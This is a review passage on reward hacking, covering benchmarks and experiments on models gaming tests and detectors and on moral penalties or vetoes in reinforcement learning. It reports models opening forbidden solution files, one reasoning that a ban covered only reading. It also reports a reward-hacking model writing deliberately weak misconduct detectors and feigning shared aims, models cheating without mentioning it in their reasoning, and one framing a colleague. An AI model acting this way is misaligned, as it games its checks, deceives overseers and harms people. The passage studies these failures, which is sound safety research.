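In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 practical coding tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded every time a model opened them. When the models were given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the instruction named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, while Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks.

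The rates without a warning are hard to interpret. A note in the folder explained that the files were there to check the benchmark, but its text, as printed in the paper, does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. In another run, where the folder was explicitly forbidden, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and reasoned that the rule covered only reading. Both runs count as exploits, but the second is much more worrying.

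How often a model games its tasks also depends heavily on the kind of shortcut. The researchers tested four of the same models on ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass is to write code that contradicts the specification. The models did this in 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward gaming, they gamed at most 2% of the tasks.

These benchmarks also do not show which kind of training caused the behaviour. The models differ in data, size and training rewards at once, and their developers use both human feedback and program-checked rewards. A model that reads a solution file may have learned to do so from a coding reward, from raters who liked quick answers or from its pretraining text.

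### From gaming a reward to wider misconduct

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to game coding rewards can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misconduct.

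Training with human feedback then made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it continued to misbehave in programming work. One would expect this if the feedback mostly covered conversations, because ratings of chat replies give little information about sabotage in a code repository. Anthropic also found that more varied safety training with human feedback helped, which supports this explanation. A partial improvement may hide the remaining misbehaviour, since a developer who tests the model by talking to it will find nothing wrong.

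Telling the model during training that it was allowed to game the reward, a method called inoculation prompting, sharply reduced its wider misconduct, although it still cheated. Strict warnings against cheating made the misconduct worse. The suggested explanation is that cheating despite a prohibition teaches a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in training Claude.

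Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced parts of this result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with exploitable tests. They also ran the same training with the exploits disabled, so any difference came from the opportunity to cheat. The models learned to cheat consistently when their instructions described the exploits, but the wider misconduct varied greatly.

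In one of the tests, a trading firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model has the chance to frame a colleague. One 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat framed the colleague in 65% of trials. Its average rate of misconduct across all six tests was only 12.8%, however, and its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. In a 120-billion-parameter model, misconduct increased little in one version of the experiment and decreased significantly in another. A stronger KL penalty also made one model more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would make the cheating harder to monitor.

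In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Misconduct on unrelated tests rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misconduct at about the level of models that had never cheated, although Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from the method.

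Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward gaming as acceptable. After this training, the model's answers described gaming favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model's answers about cheating to predict how learning to cheat will change it.

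This evidence counts against exploitable rewards more clearly than against program-checked rewards in general, because the comparison runs also used program-checked rewards and mostly did not produce the wider misconduct. No agent in the experiments exploited a predictor of human ratings, so it is unknown whether learning to do so also leads to wider misconduct.

### Text games with a learned conscience

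Text adventures, in which an agent reads a description and types its next action, offer a direct test of combining human judgement with environment reward. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) marked every morally important event in the source code of 25 commercial games from the 1980s, over 400,000 lines in total. They rated harm to others from 1 to 3 by severity. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, which makes game points a poor guide to morality.

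Their basic agent learned a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action from the game's points. To this they added a classifier that judges whether an action is immoral, which had learned from people's judgements of short everyday scenarios. The agent then chose actions by an adjusted value,

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[f(a) > \tau\right]$$

where $f(a)$ is the classifier's score and the last term is 1 if that score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 10 was enough to rule the action out in practice, so this works as a veto. In another version, the agent received a penalty of 0.5 in its reward after each action that the classifier judged immoral. The researchers also tried both methods with the true labels from the source code in place of the classifier.

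| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Game points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Points, classifier penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Points, classifier veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Points, true-label penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Points, true-label veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier's veto cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its results. The veto reduced harm throughout training as well as afterwards. This is a fair test of adding a moral judgement to environment reward, because the task, learning algorithm and starting point were the same with and without the veto, and the classifier had learned from a separate dataset.

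It is a weak test of how much the judgement limits progress, however, because every agent completed less than 4% of a game on average. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, average 14.12 points of harm per episode although they include few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent that could finish the games would have to choose between harm and progress much more often.

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, showed this conflict more clearly. It consists of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions. Labels mark deception, killing, theft and other violations, as well as gains in power. According to *AI Deception* (2023), which summarises the original results, agents trained only on reward were the best at achieving their goals and behaved unethically most often.

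Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. They trained one agent on points alone and another on points with an "artificial conscience", which lowered the value of actions that a model predicted to be harmful. They also tried a newer method that leaves the trained points-only agent unchanged but blends each of its choices with that of a classifier trained to avoid one type of violation. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations and power-seeking relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

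| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Points with conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Points only, corrected afterwards (equal weights) | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

The conscience removed about 91% of the violations that training on points had added, and lost only 11% of the gain in points. Correcting the agent after training led to slightly fewer violations but lost about 80% of the gain. Later correction is still useful for suppressing a particular behaviour without retraining. An agent that followed only the classifier for killing killed half as often as the random agent. But in some games deception is the milder alternative to killing, so avoiding one violation could increase another.

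The correction can also encourage violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues used it this way on agents that had trained with a conscience, the agents killed and deceived almost as much as the points-only agent. Good behaviour learned in training therefore gives little protection against someone who controls how the finished agent selects its actions.

The classifiers used in the correction learned from the same kind of labels that the benchmark uses to count violations, though from other games, so the measure of harm was less independent than in the 2021 study. Neither study trained an agent on predicted moral judgements alone, which would give it no reason to play the game. Both therefore show the value of combining these judgements with the game's reward, but not of replacing one with the other.

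### Whether more information in the reward helps

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward that fails because it omits something can be fixed by adding what is missing. The study trained models that answer questions about images to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The first of three rewards scored only the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a check for words describing what the image shows, with penalties for invented objects. A much larger model then judged what percentage of the trained model's replies exploited the reward.

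| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With answer keywords | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Checking the answer reduced exploitation at every size, but adding a check for words about the image made it more common again. The added check was meant to reward attention to the image, but a model could also earn points from it without looking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each plausible object named in the reply earns another 0.1. A model that looks carefully, answers correctly and names two relevant objects earns 1.2. One that answers correctly without looking and lists eight objects common in kitchens earns 1.8, unless the penalty applies to the ones it invented.

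With the answer-aware reward, reinforcement learning improved the 32-billion-parameter model's replies on average but made 26.4% of them worse.

Yao and colleagues argue that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information. In a second task, about charts, a large vision model judged whether a reply matched the image, and adding this judgement lowered the rate of exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5%. This comparison is weaker than the first because it changed the task along with the checker, and because the judge used in training was also the study's evaluator, so replies that fooled it in training might also have fooled it in the evaluation. The first comparison changed only the reward, so it shows that an unreliable addition can do harm. However, all its rewards were automatic, so it does not show whether a predictor of human ratings would be a reliable addition.

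### Letting ratings veto or penalise

In the text games, the agent's reward came from the game's points, and the classifier could only subtract from it. This limits the harm from the predictor's errors. An agent whose main reward comes from a predictor is drawn to every action the predictor overrates. If the predictor can only subtract, a good rating just spares the agent a penalty, so the agent gains from a harmful action only when that action earns reward in the environment and the predictor fails to detect it. By contrast, the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added for GPT-4o could raise a reply's score, so the model could gain from flattery itself.

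The size of the penalty matters. Let $V_s$ be the highest environment reward available by breaking a rule, $V_c$ the highest available within the rules, and $\lambda$ the penalty for each attempt in which the rule is broken. If a perfect detector applies the penalty, Shen shows that obeying the rule pays exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

Now suppose that a learned detector flags a share $d$ of the attempts that break the rule and, by mistake, a share $f$ of those that obey it. The average rewards become $V_s - \lambda d$ and $V_c - \lambda f$, so obeying pays when

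$$\lambda\,(d - f) > V_s - V_c$$

With $V_s = 1$ and $V_c = 0.7$, a perfect detector needs a penalty above 0.3. A detector with $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ needs one only slightly larger, above 0.375. But if the agent finds a violation that the detector never flags, $d$ is zero for that behaviour and no penalty is large enough. Raising $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, because false alarms then lower the value of the obedient strategy further, while the value of the undetected violation stays the same. The developer has to improve the detector instead, for example by having people label the highest-value behaviour that it does not flag.

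A veto has the same blind spot, but it does not depend on getting $\lambda$ right. This may explain why, with true labels, the veto left so little harm in the 2021 games while the penalty left ten times as much. A penalty of 0.5 was probably too small to outweigh the points that some immoral actions earned. With the imperfect classifier, the two methods were much closer. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a penalty, unlike a veto, can come after the action and take its consequences into account. The classifier in their veto judged only the typed command, and a command such as "open the valve" may be harmless or deadly depending on the situation.

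False alarms do more harm under a veto than under a penalty, because the agent can never take a good action that the predictor wrongly blocks. If the kitchen robot's predictor vetoes every use of a knife, the robot cannot prepare food. A penalty would let it use the knife when the task is valuable enough. A designer might therefore reserve the veto for irreversible harm and use penalties for the rest, as with the safety costs learned from feedback described earlier.

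Shen provides the best recent evidence that a penalty can produce a policy that is both capable and obedient. He trained the same starting model with the same algorithm, but subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt in which the model broke a rule. It then exceeded the request limit in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 75.0% after training on task reward alone. It had learned to follow the limit in force, not simply to avoid the outside service. When the instructions allowed more requests, it used them, and its genuine work reached 0.965, well above the starting model's 0.834.

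The effect carried over to new kinds of work. In 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed partway through, both models did all of the work, but the model trained with the penalty broke no rules in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to break rules was less effective. It reduced the rule-breaking but did not eliminate it.

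The two models differed only in the penalty, so the comparison isolates its effect. However, the penalty came from a program that inspected the full record of each attempt, and the same checks later measured the violations. A predictor of human ratings would miss some violations, and the agent could learn to commit those. The experiment therefore supports adding a separate check on conduct to the environment reward, but it doesn't show how well a learned check would work in the program's place.
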